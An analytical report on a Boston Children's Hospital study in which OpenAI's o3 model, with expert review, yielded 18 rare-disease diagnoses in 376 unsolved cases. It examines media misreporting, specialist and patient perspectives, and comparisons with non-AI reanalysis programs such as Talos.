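All three articles took the number and at least one quotation, word for word, from the customer story. They quote John Brownstein, the hospital's chief innovation officer (Catherine Brownstein is a different person), on combining genetic information, symptoms, literature and AI reasoning "to deliver diagnoses to families." Çelebi also quotes him on bringing hope to families. The customer story came out three weeks before the study and describes the hospital's AI program as a whole, but in articles about the study, the quotations read like comments on its results.

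All three articles also take two other figures from the same page, 60,000 hours saved and $7 million worth of labor. These come from more than 50 automations across the hospital's operations, which OpenAI says include work on invoices and surgical scheduling. The study did not measure whether the model saved time, but a reader who sees the 60,000 hours a paragraph or two below the 18 diagnoses could easily think the study found those savings. TechBriefly also changed "redeployed labor" to "labor savings," but redeployed staff have moved to other work, and the hospital may still be paying them.

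### Where the $50 million came from

Çelebi wrote that OpenAI had committed $50 million to support the hospital's AI initiatives. TechBriefly reported that the collaboration between the hospital and OpenAI had "received" the money. The two articles appeared on the same day and share much of their wording, so they are probably not independent reports.

Both are wrong. The sum is the budget of the whole NextGenAI consortium, which Boston Children's shares with 14 other institutions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), the University of Oxford was using the company's models to transcribe rare texts, and Texas A&M was using its share to teach people about generative AI. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that Harvard's share would go to projects at its law and medical schools and its data science initiative. An equal split would have given each institution about $3.3 million,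 some of it in computing instead of cash, but OpenAI never said it would divide the money equally.

The two sites were right to link the project to NextGenAI, whose announcement lists work by Harvard and Boston Children's researchers on faster diagnosis of rare diseases among its examples. But they wrongly attributed the whole program's budget to one hospital.

The Manton Center's grant for its next tool came from the OpenAI Foundation, which is easy to confuse with OpenAI itself. On OpenAI's own panel, Catherine Brownstein said the grant was "from OpenAI". The host, an OpenAI employee, later interrupted to clarify that it came from the foundation, and she agreed.

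### Which reports held up best?

Five of the articles can be compared point by point.

| Report | Gives the 376 cases | Mentions rediscoveries | Mentions laboratory confirmation | Gives the study's limits | Adds "more than 40" | Ties $50 million to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony (ABC News) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Radio Big Boy (iHeartRadio) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
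| TechBriefly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Çelebi (Dataconomy) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| TechInformed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

ABC's article has the least accurate opening of the five, but further down it is better than most. After the first three paragraphs, Anthony, a doctor training in psychiatry, told readers that experts made the final diagnosis and that a certified laboratory confirmed each one before the family heard. Anthony also explained that a study of old cases cannot show how the tool would perform on new ones, that the researchers did not measure time saved, cost or changes in patients' care, and that larger studies at several hospitals should come next.

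The article's figure of six to ten minutes per case is only the model's run time, but readers could easily mistake it for the time a diagnosis takes.

TechInformed gave the fullest account, with the results for each group, the trials on solved cases and a paragraph on limits. CLP, a trade magazine for clinical laboratories, also gave the yield for each group and cautioned that the psychosis group was small. The trade reports were accurate partly because they closely followed OpenAI's page, which gave the 376 cases in its subheading and discussed limitations at length. TechInformed also took its quotations from Catherine Brownstein and Beggs from that page, as it acknowledges for Brownstein's. NBC and ABC did reporting of their own. NBC spoke to doctors outside the project, and ABC interviewed a patient.

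Harvard Medical School, which has a stake in the work, also described it cautiously. Its page for a short video, *AI Model Could Help With Difficult Pediatric Genetic Diagnosis*, calls the model an "evidence-sifting assistant" that helped to "surface leads" in 18 cases, which is close to what happened.

Spichak, in a later report for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covered the study alongside ThinkRare, an algorithm from the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario. ThinkRare flags the records of children at the hospital's clinics who may have a rare disease, so that doctors can test them. The Boston model was used at a later stage, on patients whose tests had already failed to give a diagnosis.

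In August, the English-language site of the Greek newspaper To Vima carried a Wall Street Journal article on AI and rare disease. It includes Fidji Simo, a former OpenAI executive who has used ChatGPT to analyze her own genome without specialists to check each candidate, which the Boston team had.

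## What did outside specialists and patients say?

NBC News asked two specialists who had no part in the study for comment, and both were positive. Their remarks, which appear in NBC News Clone's copy of the report, are the most direct public assessments of the result by outsiders. Much of the other praise came from the study's authors or from OpenAI. Specialists have published little criticism.

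### Specialists outside the study

Adam Rodman is a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and an expert on the use of AI in medicine. In a note to NBC, he called a 5% yield "truly meaningful" and said the method could become a "significant screening tool" for hospitals with large backlogs of cases to reanalyze.

Screening here means a quick first pass that shows specialists where to look. The idea is reasonable, given the size of the Manton Center's own backlog. But a screening tool is only useful if it saves specialists more time than they spend checking its suggestions. Whether the model would shorten a backlog depends largely on how long reviewers spent on candidates that did not lead to a diagnosis, which the Boston team did not measure.

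Chunhua Weng, a professor of bioinformatics at Columbia University, called the paper a "wonderful" contribution. She also told NBC that "the appropriate use of LLMs in diagnosis requires careful attention to trustworthiness," and that people must still review the results rigorously. The authors had said much the same about review.

Both comments were short reactions for an NBC news story published the day the paper came out. NBC did not introduce either specialist as a clinical geneticist, the kind of doctor most likely to use such a tool.

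People inside the project made larger claims. Besides Brownstein's "total game changer," NBC quoted Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's head of health, who said the company did not want to "overhype this" but hoped people would notice what was possible "with even just the version of ChatGPT that's in their pocket today." The study gives little support for the second part of that remark, because the model worked from packets that specialists had prepared. In its own account of the study, OpenAI warns that the study is not evidence that patients should use its models to diagnose disease.

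### Criticism and caution

The large American patient organizations, such as the National Organization for Rare Disorders and Global Genes, do not appear to have commented publicly on the study. The complaint that followed Najeeb Al-Shorbaji's question on the HIFA forum was about a newspaper's account of the study. Finlayson and Rehm wrote an editorial for *NEJM AI*, but it was mainly about what happens when patients run their own genomes through AI.

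Genetic counselors have a direct interest in the work because they often explain results to families. Their American professional body, the National Society of Genetic Counselors, included the editorial in a digest of AI news in summer 2026. The digest's summary says that a general-purpose AI platform found new diagnoses in about 4.8% of unsolved cases "with minimal expert input." That last phrase is misleading, because specialists did much of the work before and after each run. In their introduction, the digest's editors ask whether counselors who turn to AI "risk outsourcing the very critical thinking skills" they need to challenge assumptions and speak up for patients. Their question is about AI in general, and they do not assess the Boston study.

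Experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Vinas found that doctors kept following an AI's meaningless labels. She told Spichak that researchers now need to find out whether doctors make the same errors in real clinics, and to develop procedures that help people catch an AI's mistakes.

Alexandre White-Brown, a genetic counselor who manages the Canadian ThinkRare project, also told Spichak that it would be naive to deny that medical data is worse for patients who are not white and for those from rural areas. The comment was about ThinkRare, which searches health records, but genetic analysis has a related problem. *Caring for Rare Genetic Disease* (Horn, Wynn and Douzgou Houge, 2026) notes that a large British and Irish sequencing project had lower diagnostic rates among patients of non-European ancestry. Neither the Boston study's abstract nor OpenAI's account breaks down the 18 diagnoses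 by ancestry.

Geneticists had seen very mixed results from language models before the Boston study. Salisbury's *Brilliant or Bumbling?* describes two talks at an annual meeting of the American Society of Human Genetics. In one, the genetic counselor Ivy Bethea reported giving 40 invented cases, based on real genetic conditions, to several language models and to board-certified geneticists. The models scored much higher, partly because the geneticists tended to give less specific diagnoses. Bethea still saw the models only as assistants, saying they "don't replace clinical reasoning."

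In the other talk, a team from Columbia described testing five free AI tools on six scenarios about inherited kidney disease. Three of the five made recommendations that contradicted clinical guidelines, and some of the answers were so bad that the audience laughed. The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast between the two studies, because naming a disease from a tidy description is easier than advising a patient what to do about it. The Boston model only had to name diseases, though from much messier data.

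### Kyra Benton

Kyra Benton was nine when her mother noticed that she was not getting as low in her karate stances as before. She was also slowing down at soccer practice and walking and running on her toes. Her pediatrician could not explain the weakness and referred her to a specialist. Neither a neuromuscular expert in New York nor, later, Boston Children's Hospital could explain it. Her heart also became seriously affected. By age 13, she had had a tracheotomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe, and depended on a ventilator and a wheelchair. Her condition has since plateaued.

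The Manton Center called Benton in the summer of 2025, shortly before her 28th birthday. She recalled the caller saying, "we know it's been about 15 years, but we have some news for you." A frameshift variant in the *HSPB8* gene causes her myofibrillar myopathy. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and a frameshift adds or removes a number of DNA letters that isn't a multiple of three, which garbles the instructions after that point.

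The dates help explain why earlier doctors had missed it. Researchers first described the muscle disease caused by this gene in 2015, according to Kordala and King's *Ending HSPB8 Myopathy*. If the caller's "15 years" is right, the hospital had taken on Benton's case about five years earlier. At that point, even a perfect reading of her DNA would not have led to this diagnosis. By the time of the call, the link had been published for about ten years.

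Kordala and King represent Cure HSPB8, a patient group now called Cure MFM13. They describe the disease as beginning in adulthood, with only a few dozen known patients, but Benton's began when she was nine. OpenAI acknowledges that a damaging *HSPB8* variant in the neuromuscular group, presumably hers, did not perfectly match the gene's best-known disorder. The researchers suspect that the gene can cause a wider range of illness than doctors have recognized, but they say testing this will take more cases and laboratory work. For now, the experience of patients who fell ill as adults may be a poor guide to what Benton can expect.

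The disease has no treatment. Benton told Anthony that she and her family had not expected an answer in her lifetime, and that the diagnosis had brought "clarity and closure." "At the very least it's nice to have a name," she said. The diagnosis has also put her in touch with others who have the disease. Neither OpenAI nor ABC reports any change in her medical care as a result.

Benton was surprised to learn that AI had played a part. She told NBC that she is generally not much in favor of it, but that in a case like hers it can lead to breakthroughs that change people's lives. She told ABC that AI could be very useful to researchers working on complicated cases, but that "we do have to be very cautious," and that patients facing life-changing news want a person who cares and listens.

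### Stav Rones

Stav Rones opened OpenAI's July panel discussion with his own story. He grew up in the Boston area, where he rowed and played baseball and basketball. As a teenager, he began to have pain and trouble with certain movements that other players didn't have. He said it took at least three or four years to learn that the problem was neurological, and at least another five to learn that it was genetic. During that time, he received a wrong diagnosis.

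Rones is now a software engineer in Miami. He said that before he had the right diagnosis, he might have been unknowingly making his condition worse. Once he had it, he could meet others with the disease and follow the work of companies looking for treatments. One of the biggest benefits for him was in family planning, because he learned how the disease could affect any children he had and what medical technology could do about it. Beggs added that the diagnosis had allowed Rones to contact a company developing a drug for his condition.

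His story is good evidence of what a diagnosis can do for a patient, but it is weak evidence about AI. OpenAI introduced Rones as a research participant at the Manton Center, and nobody at the event said that he was among the study's 18 diagnoses or that a language model had helped with his.

OpenAI featured both patients, who had good news to share. The coverage includes no account from anyone whose case was among the 358 that ended without a diagnosis.

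### What a diagnosis changes when there is no treatment

Treatment for a neuromuscular disease is mostly supportive. Beggs gave the example of surgery to straighten a spine curved by weak muscles, which doctors can do without knowing which gene is responsible. On the panel, Beggs said that a genetic diagnosis leads to a specific therapy for only a small subset of patients today. For other patients, the diagnosis has to be useful in some other way.

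In *Large-scale evaluation of outcomes after a genetic diagnosis in children*, Copeland, Low and colleagues (2024) measured many of these. They followed up patients from the Deciphering Developmental Disorders study, which sequenced the exomes of people with severe, unexplained developmental conditions across the United Kingdom and Ireland. Regional genetics services supplied information on 4,237 of the 5,010 patients with a likely genetic diagnosis. These patients had more than 800 different conditions, and half were 11 or older when the result arrived. Staff read each patient's clinical notes and answered a standard set of questions about what had happened since the diagnosis.

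| What the notes recorded after the diagnosis | Number | Share of 4,237 |
|---|---|---|
| Family received information about the condition | 3,214 | 76% |
| Patient's medical management changed | 1,183 | 28% |
| Research or clinical trials were available | 1,207 | 28% |
| Clinician discussed prenatal or embryo testing | 1,204 | 28% |
| Patient began further tests or screening | 903 | 21% |
| Family joined in a patient support group | 880 | 21% |
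| Patient began a disease-specific treatment | 85 | 2% |
| Diagnosis led to an adverse outcome | 20 | 0.5% |

The most common medical change was more monitoring. Once doctors know the disease, they can look for complications it is likely to cause. They most often referred these patients to heart, kidney and eye specialists. Some patients began preventive treatment, for example to reduce the risk of a detached retina in Stickler syndrome. For another 20 patients, doctors stopped or avoided a drug that the diagnosis showed to be unsuitable. Judging by the notes, an earlier diagnosis could have spared 10% of patients some procedures, such as MRI scans and muscle biopsies.

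A diagnosis does not guarantee any of this. People with a *CTNNB1* disorder have a 40% risk of retinal detachment and need regular eye checks to prevent blindness, but Copeland and colleagues found no consistent pattern of referrals to eye specialists among the 30 patients who had it. They suggest incomplete records may partly explain this. The share of patients whose management changed ranged from 11% at one regional center to 52% at another. The researchers think differences in staffing may be a reason.

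If the 28% figure applied to the Boston study, about five of the 18 diagnoses would have changed the patient's care, and probably none would have led to a specific treatment. This estimate is rough because the Boston group included adults with muscle disease and two children who had died.

Other studies give much higher figures. Horn and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the clinical usefulness of genome sequencing at 77%. *Population-scale genomic medicine with the Hong Kong Genome Project* reports 88.2%, or 488 patients. Their search for a diagnosis had lasted 13 years on average. The Hong Kong researchers counted potential changes in management, while Copeland and colleagues looked for changes that clinicians had recorded in the notes. That difference probably explains much of the gap, so Copeland and colleagues' British and Irish figure is the better guide to what happens in practice.

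The consequences for relatives depend on how the patient got the variant. If it is new in the child, the parents' chance of having another affected child is usually low. If each parent carries one faulty copy of the same gene, the chance is one in four in every pregnancy. About 68% of the British and Irish patients had a new variant in a gene where one faulty copy is enough, which means many of their parents could have learned that their risk was low. But half of the parents were 43 or older by the time of the result, and only 6% of families had a confirmed pregnancy afterwards. An answer ten years earlier is more useful to a couple who want another child. For the two Boston families whose children had died, learning the risk to future children may be the most practical use of the diagnosis.

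A result can also explain illness in people who were not being tested. Beggs described sequencing a sick child and finding, by chance, a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. The child had inherited it from the mother, a nurse. Her own mother, sister and aunt had all had breast cancer without knowing it was genetic. Brownstein recalled a family with a condition in three generations, whose diagnosis finally gave a 91-year-old relative an explanation.

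Some benefits of a diagnosis are not medical. Researchers call these personal utility, and *Value of a Genetic Diagnosis* divides them into effects on what people do, feel, understand and share with others. White-Brown told Spichak about Antony, a boy whom ThinkRare flagged and doctors diagnosed with Chung-Jansen syndrome when he was ten. His mother and brothers also had it. White-Brown said the most important benefit for the family was access to help at school, which they had not been able to get before the diagnosis.

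Access to trials is less certain. Research or trials were available for 28% of the British and Irish patients, but the figure does not show how many took part or benefited. For very rare diseases, finding the patients is part of the research. Cure HSPB8 has set up a worldwide registry to learn how the disease develops and how many people have it. Someone without a genetic diagnosis would not know to join. Similarly, Brownstein told NBC that the center can now find the patients from the seven rediscoveries straight away if a therapy appears.

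### When a diagnosis disappoints

The rate of adverse outcomes in the British and Irish study almost certainly understates distress. Copeland and colleagues counted 20 families in which anxiety about the diagnosis led to extra clinic appointments, so the figure would leave out parents whose worry did not lead to one.

Horn and colleagues describe families frustrated that a diagnosis comes with little information about the future and no treatment or trial. They cite a survey by Unique, a British charity for people with rare chromosome and gene disorders, where Wynn works. Of 2,154 responses, 70% mentioned anxiety and 51% isolation. The survey covered the whole experience of having such a disorder or caring for someone who does, so it cannot show how much of this distress came from the diagnosis. It does suggest that many people still feel anxious and alone after a diagnosis.

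One of the article's illustrative cases, which the authors based partly on clinical experience, shows how a correct result can have bad consequences. A pediatrician tells a couple that their child has a very rare syndrome, but the couple must wait four months to see someone who knows more about it. Meanwhile, they read about the syndrome online and find symptoms that their child does not have. The mother becomes pregnant unexpectedly, and by the time of the appointment the couple are asking for an urgent termination.

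Horn and colleagues, who were not writing about the Boston study, warn that expanding sequencing without more counselors and follow-up care could leave families waiting for an explanation instead of a test. The same could happen if AI worked through the backlogs that Rodman described, because every added diagnosis would need a laboratory test and a conversation with the family.

Even so, people without an answer seem to want someone to keep looking. *Patients offered genomic testing for rare disease and cancer* compares what patients valued about their tests after getting the results. The about 280 people who had not received an informative result most valued knowing that someone might re-examine their stored data to find an answer, while those who had received one most valued knowing the cause and having information for their relatives.

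## How much does a yield of 4.8 percent show?

Adam Rodman, one of two outside specialists NBC consulted, called a 5% yield "truly meaningful." The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how much of that yield is due to the AI. The team did not give the same 376 files to specialists working without the model, or run them through one of the older reanalysis programs. Jaech and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their abstract by calling for larger studies with "comparator baselines."

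Even without the model, carefully reanalyzing these cases would probably have produced some new diagnoses, because genetic knowledge had grown since the center first analyzed them.

It is also unclear how recently anyone had looked at these cases. Catherine Brownstein told NBC that the hospital routinely screens its patients' genomes against newly identified genes, often without finding anything. On OpenAI's panel, Alan Beggs said that in many cases the center had looked years ago and had not had a chance to go back. Both statements can be true, because a quick check for new genes is much less thorough than a full review. But 18 diagnoses would be more impressive if someone had screened the files last year than if no one had looked at them for a decade.

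### Eighteen diagnoses or eleven?

OpenAI counts the seven rediscoveries among the 18 diagnoses. The abstract lists the seven separately from its 18 "new local diagnoses," so a reader could add the two numbers and get 25.

The word "local" probably explains the difference. A diagnosis already made at another hospital is still new to the Boston research record. NBC, citing the paper, also reported that seven of the center's diagnoses were rediscoveries. Those seven are almost certainly among the 18. That leaves 11 diagnoses that, as far as the team knew, nobody had made before, or 2.9% of the 376 cases (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 5.2%).

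All 18 diagnoses are evidence that the workflow can find the cause of a disease in a messy file. Seven of them are especially useful evidence because another team had independently reached the same answer, so only the other 11 count as new diagnoses.

Brownstein replies that rediscoveries still matter because the center can now find those patients if a treatment appears. That benefit comes from having a complete record, which the center could have obtained without AI by asking the families or their doctors whether the patients had received a diagnosis since enrolling.

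Asking them would also have let the team calculate what share of the diagnoses made elsewhere the workflow had found, which the study does not measure. Some of the 358 patients who remain unsolved in the Boston record may also have a diagnosis from elsewhere that the model missed. Finding seven out of eight would be excellent, but seven out of 30 would be poor. This would also be a fairer test than the trials on solved cases, because the team had not used these patients to improve its prompt.

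### The effect of the sudden deaths

The mix of cases matters as much as the rediscoveries. Without the 200 sudden deaths, the yield among the other 176 patients is 9.1%. That shouldn't be quoted as the study's "real" yield, since leaving out the group with the worst result makes any method look better. Sudden deaths are a legitimate but hard use of reanalysis, because many have no single-gene cause and a child who seemed healthy may have few recorded symptoms to match with a gene. But most other reanalysis studies include few or no sudden deaths, so a comparison with them should exclude this group.

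A fair comparison should probably exclude the rediscoveries too. Neither the abstract nor OpenAI's account gives the number of rediscoveries in each group, but at most two of the 11 new diagnoses were for sudden deaths. The other three groups therefore had between nine and 11 new diagnoses among their 176 patients, a yield of 5.1 to 6.3%. If other studies also counted some rediscoveries without noticing, this range makes the Boston team's yield look slightly too low by comparison.

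### What other reanalysis studies found

Reviews of reanalysis give yields higher than 4.8%. *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* (2025), a perspective article from McGill University, cites additional diagnoses in 13 to 22% of previously unsolved cases. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found an average yield of 10% (confidence interval 6 to 13%) for reanalysis roughly two years after the first analysis.

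Yields vary even more among individual studies, partly because researchers define reanalysis differently. In *A three-year follow-up study evaluating clinical utility of exome sequencing*, researchers diagnosed 12 of 46 patients, or 26%. But they had resequenced stored DNA from 34 of the 46, so most of these patients had new data as well as a new interpretation. The group was also small and came from a clinic's first round of exome tests, so no earlier reanalysis had already solved the easier cases.

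Large projects that relied on existing data report much lower yields. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes an automated search for variants already known to cause disease, which was one part of the European Solve-RD project. *Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser* (2024) covers patients from Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project. Exomiser is a widely used program that ranks variants by how damaging they look and how well the gene matches the patient's symptoms. *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes* covers patients with rare neurodevelopmental diseases. The Australian figures in the table come from the Talos program.

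| Patients | Method | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manton Center, all 18 diagnoses | Language model with expert review | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |
| Manton Center, without rediscoveries | Language model with expert review | 376 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Australian studies and one laboratory | Talos | 4,735 | 241 | 5.1% |
| Solve-RD | Automated search for known variants | 4,411 | 120 | 2.7% |
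| 100,000 Genomes Project | Exomiser | 24,015 | 463 | 2% |
| Neurodevelopmental patients | Updated databases and software | 553 | 33 | 6% |
| Three-year follow-up | Mostly new sequencing | 46 | 12 | 26% |

The Solve-RD researchers were still investigating other candidates when they published, so their 2.7% is a minimum.

Heavily reviewed cases yield less because earlier reviewers have already solved many of the solvable ones. Suppose a hospital has 100 unsolved cases and current knowledge is enough to solve ten. A good first reanalysis solves eight, a yield of 8%. A second team with an equally good method then starts with 92 cases and can solve at most two, a yield of about 2%.

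This happened in the Australian project, which used one program on the same patients throughout. After the first pass, the researchers reran Talos every month, for 29 cycles in all. The first pass produced 92% of the diagnoses, and all the later cycles together produced only about 20.

The age of the files, however, should raise the yield. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* notes that OMIM, a standard catalog of genetic disorders, adds about 200 entries a year, so a file last opened ten years ago predates about 2,000 of them. The Manton Center's cases had accumulated over 10 to 15 years, and several teams had examined many of them at some point. Its patients were therefore hard to diagnose, but there was also a lot of new knowledge to check their files against. OpenAI says that single-digit gains are normal for heavily reviewed cases. Results from the large projects support this,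 and also show that such gains are possible without a language model.

### Talos, the closest comparison

Talos is the most useful comparison because it does a similar job without an LLM. Researchers at the Centre for Population Genomics, Australian Genomics, the Broad Institute and Microsoft developed the program. *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (2026) describes Talos and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in the same month as the Boston study.

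According to Microsoft's *Talos*, an article by two of the researchers, the program checks a patient's existing variants against two public databases, ClinVar and PanelApp Australia, each time it runs. PanelApp Australia lists which genes cause which diseases and how people inherit them. Talos then applies fixed rules to select variants likely to meet the ACMG/AMP criteria, using the family's inheritance pattern and, where available, the patient's symptoms. On later runs, it reports only variants for which the evidence has changed.

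The researchers first tested the tool on 1,089 patients whose cases human analysts had already reviewed. In families with data from both parents, it found 90% of the known diagnoses it was designed to detect and returned only about 1.3 candidate variants per family. They then ran it on 4,735 people who were still undiagnosed after earlier tests and made 241 diagnoses. Accredited laboratories confirmed every variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a standard close to the Boston team's.

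Talos's yield of 5.1% is well within the Boston study's confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.5%. Among neurodevelopmental patients, the Boston workflow diagnosed 10 of 100 and Talos diagnosed roughly 5 to 6%, but that difference could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the Boston result is 4.9 to 17.6%. Some of the ten Boston diagnoses may also have been rediscoveries.

The patients differed in other ways. Most of the Australian patients had no sequencing data from their parents, which makes a case harder to solve, whereas most of the Boston packets included data from both parents. But the Australian group was unselected, and many of its patients may have had only one previous analysis, both of which would make its cases easier to solve. The published figures don't show which effect was larger, so the two results can't establish that either method is better.

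A program like Talos could probably have made some of the Boston diagnoses easily, because public databases already listed several of the variants as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and Talos checks for such listings. Others would probably have been harder. Talos applies its rules to one gene at a time, so it is poorly suited to the patient whose disorder came from *TTN* and *SRPK3* together. It also would not have proposed *S1PR1* as a cause of vitiligo, because no curated database contains that link.

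Boston Children's has its own reanalysis program that could have served as a comparison. *Automated reanalysis of clinical genomic data in undiagnosed patients*, a conference abstract, describes a partly automated system built on data from more than 15,500 patients and relatives. The system uses several existing programs to produce a shortlist, from which a central review board picks candidates to send to each patient's doctor. A 2026 paper by Rockowitz and colleagues appears to cover the same system. A podcast summary of that paper, Base by Base's *Episode 314*, reports candidate diagnostic variants in 2% of the cases reviewed.

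That 2% can't be compared directly with the language model's 4.8%, because the 2% counts candidates, some of which may never become diagnoses. According to the conference abstract, some doctors had left the hospital, some international patients were hard to reach and some patients had died. The 2% also came from five years of clinical tests, while the Manton Center's files went back much further. Only running both methods on the same 376 cases would show which finds more.

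### How many candidates did reviewers check for each diagnosis?

Two methods with the same yield can require very different amounts of work. Beggs said the model usually proposed between two and half a dozen variants per case. At that rate, 376 cases would produce 752 to 2,256 candidates, or about 42 to 125 for each of the 18 diagnoses. Counting only the 11 new diagnoses, there would be about 68 to 205 candidates for each. These figures are illustrations based on Beggs's rough range, not counts from the study.

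At least two people reviewed each candidate. If each spent 15 minutes on it, the reviews would have taken between 376 and 1,128 hours, or 21 to 63 hours per diagnosis. The true figure could be much lower, because an expert can dismiss some variants at a glance and reviewers used the model's confidence scores to focus on the best candidates. It could also be higher, since Brownstein sometimes spends several hours on a single variant.

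Researchers told Anthony that each case took six to ten minutes, which would add up to only 38 to 63 hours for the whole study. Even if specialists spent only 15 minutes on each candidate, their part would have taken far longer than the model's.

The workflow may still have saved a great deal of time compared with a fully manual review. If reviewing a case manually takes one eight-hour day, 376 cases would take about 3,000 hours, and NBC reported that some cases might take an analyst days. Brownstein told Anthony that the model lets the team spend its time reviewing data "rather than going down rabbit holes." But persuasive wrong candidates can also waste the team's time, and OpenAI acknowledges that the researchers did not measure the work that false positives created, the time saved, the cost or the clinicians' effort.

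Reviewers seem to have less to check for each diagnosis with the older programs. At 1.3 candidates per patient, Talos would have produced about 6,200 candidates for its 241 diagnoses, or about 26 each. This is also a rough estimate, because the 1.3 comes from families with both parents' data, and most patients in the large Australian group had no parental data. In the Solve-RD project, specialists solved about one in five (21.2%) of the cases in which the automated search had prioritized a variant, while the Boston reviewers solved about one in 21 of the cases they gave the model.

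Microsoft explains that the Talos team kept the list short because reviewers' time limits reanalysis in practice. As a result, Talos misses some diagnoses, including some that involve recessive variants ClinVar did not list as harmful. Human analysts had accepted these variants because of laboratory experiments or because the patient's two variants were on opposite copies of the gene. A language model that reads papers might catch some of these, which would be a good reason to accept a longer list. The Boston figures don't show whether the extra diagnoses are worth the extra work for a hospital.

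Computing costs probably wouldn't decide the matter. Microsoft reports that preparing 1,000 genomes for Talos cost about $11 and that each monthly rerun cost a few cents per group of patients. OpenAI has not published the cost of the Boston runs, but with either method, a few hours of a geneticist's time would probably cost more than the computing for one patient.

### Was it reasoning, or just newer information?

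On OpenAI's panel, Suyash Shringarpure did not settle how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning and how much from the team's careful preparation of the data. Shringarpure hopes future models will be able to work from a patient's full medical record and whole genome file without that preparation, but said the team had not tested this.

Studies that didn't use a language model show how much a hospital can gain from newer information and better software. Of the 241 Talos diagnoses, 78 came from links between genes and diseases that researchers had discovered since the original test, and 54 from new evidence about a particular variant. The other 109 came from better analysis, such as looking for types of variant that the first laboratory had not examined or loosening an overly narrow symptom filter. Among the 33 neurodevelopmental patients diagnosed on reanalysis, only eight diagnoses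 depended on a new entry in OMIM, and the earlier software process had missed the variant in the other 25.

Nobody has published a similar breakdown for the Boston diagnoses, but the examples suggest a mixture. In some cases, such as Kyra Benton's, the link between the gene and the disease was already in the literature, so the main achievement was getting the case re-examined with current information.

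Even then, keeping information current is hard. According to Microsoft, 59% of the Talos diagnoses that relied on a new gene-disease link used a link that OMIM had not yet added. A hospital that checked only OMIM would have missed those diagnoses. A model that searches the literature directly can use new links before a curator adds them, but it may also use weak claims that a curator would have rejected.

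The DiGeorge syndrome case is the best evidence that the model reasoned, because the deletion was not in the table and the model had to infer it. But the deletion was missing because of how the team had prepared the data. Talos can handle large deletions if other software first detects them in the sequencing data, and such changes were among the main sources of its new neurodevelopmental diagnoses. A conventional program with the right input might have found the child's deletion without inference. The two-gene explanations and the *S1PR1* hypothesis are harder to attribute to a database update, though *S1PR1* remains unproven and is not one of the 18.

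Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same packets to a conventional program, to the model with its literature search turned off, and to specialists working alone. A hospital could also use fixed rules to choose the candidates and an AI tool to read the literature, which would make it easier to see what each part contributed. *Evidence Aggregator* (Twede and Conard, 2025) describes such a tool, which searches the literature and compiles notes on possible links between genes and disease so that analysts can get through more cases.

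### Other tests of AI on rare diseases

Researchers had already tested language models on other difficult cases. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten diagnostic odyssey for patients with rare diseases* (2025) describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* led by Cathy Shyr. The team used solved cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a program supported by the National Institutes of Health for patients whom other doctors could not diagnose. The researchers gave language models the clinical information, checked whether they could identify the final diagnosis, and compared the results with those of earlier clinical review. Vanderbilt reports that the AI tools identified diagnoses for patients in the network.

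The task in Shyr's study was easier than the one in Boston. Every patient in that study had a diagnosis to find, whereas many of the Boston patients may have a condition that nobody can yet identify from their data. Naming a diagnosis already on record is also much less demanding than reaching a new one, confirming it in a laboratory and returning it to the family.

Shyr's study has two advantages in its design. The answers were known, so the researchers could count misses as well as successes. They also had the earlier clinical review as a baseline, which the Boston study lacked.

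*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) went further and tested AI assistance for physicians in a randomized trial. Random assignment is the standard way to find out whether a tool changes the result, because it makes the groups with and without the tool similar in other respects.

The researchers also compared their model with four older programs: PhenoBrain, PubCaseFinder, LIRICAL and Exomiser. The first three match a patient's symptoms with known diseases. Exomiser normally combines symptoms with genetic variants, but the researchers ran it on symptoms alone. That is reasonable for a test of diagnosis from symptoms, though a hospital can learn little from it about whether a language model would beat Exomiser on stored genomes, the data the Boston team was reanalyzing.

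The Talos researchers ran that kind of comparison on genetic data, though without a language model. When reviewers could look at every variant on Exomiser's long list, Talos and Exomiser did not differ significantly in how many diagnoses they found. When reviewers looked at only the top five variants, Talos found significantly more, and its lead was larger when they looked at only the top one. The programs also found different variants, so the researchers recommend using both.

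The same could be true of o3 and Talos. A hospital gains little by adding the language model if it mostly finds what a free program would have found, but even a few diagnoses that the program would have missed could justify the cost. The total of 18 diagnoses does not show how many the program would also have found, so it is not enough to tell which is the case.

### OpenAI's interest in the result

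Both OpenAI and the hospital had an interest in a good result. OpenAI made the model and took part in the study. In its customer story, OpenAI describes Boston Children's as an enterprise customer with a secure internal version of ChatGPT. More than a third of the hospital's staff use AI in their daily work, and its leaders plan to keep refining models with OpenAI.

These interests are unlikely to have produced false diagnoses, because the team had fixed its definition in advance and a certified laboratory had to confirm each variant. A company's influence is harder to rule out in other decisions, such as which patients to include, whether to test a cheaper alternative, and which cases to publicize. The study's biggest weakness is that it has no comparison, which is also convenient for a company that sells the model. OpenAI didn't necessarily leave it out on purpose, since early studies of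 a new method often have no comparison group, and the authors ask for one in the next study.

OpenAI's own account is also more candid than a typical product announcement and lists most of the study's limits, but its customer story is less careful.

It is also not unusual for developers to test their own systems. Microsoft helped build and evaluate Talos, and the article on Talos describes it as straightforward to deploy on cloud services such as Azure, which Microsoft sells. But Talos is open source, so a skeptical laboratory can inspect its rules and run the same version on its own patients' data. OpenAI has not released o3's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so outsiders can use the model only as long as the company makes it available.

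## How does this differ from asking a chatbot for health advice?

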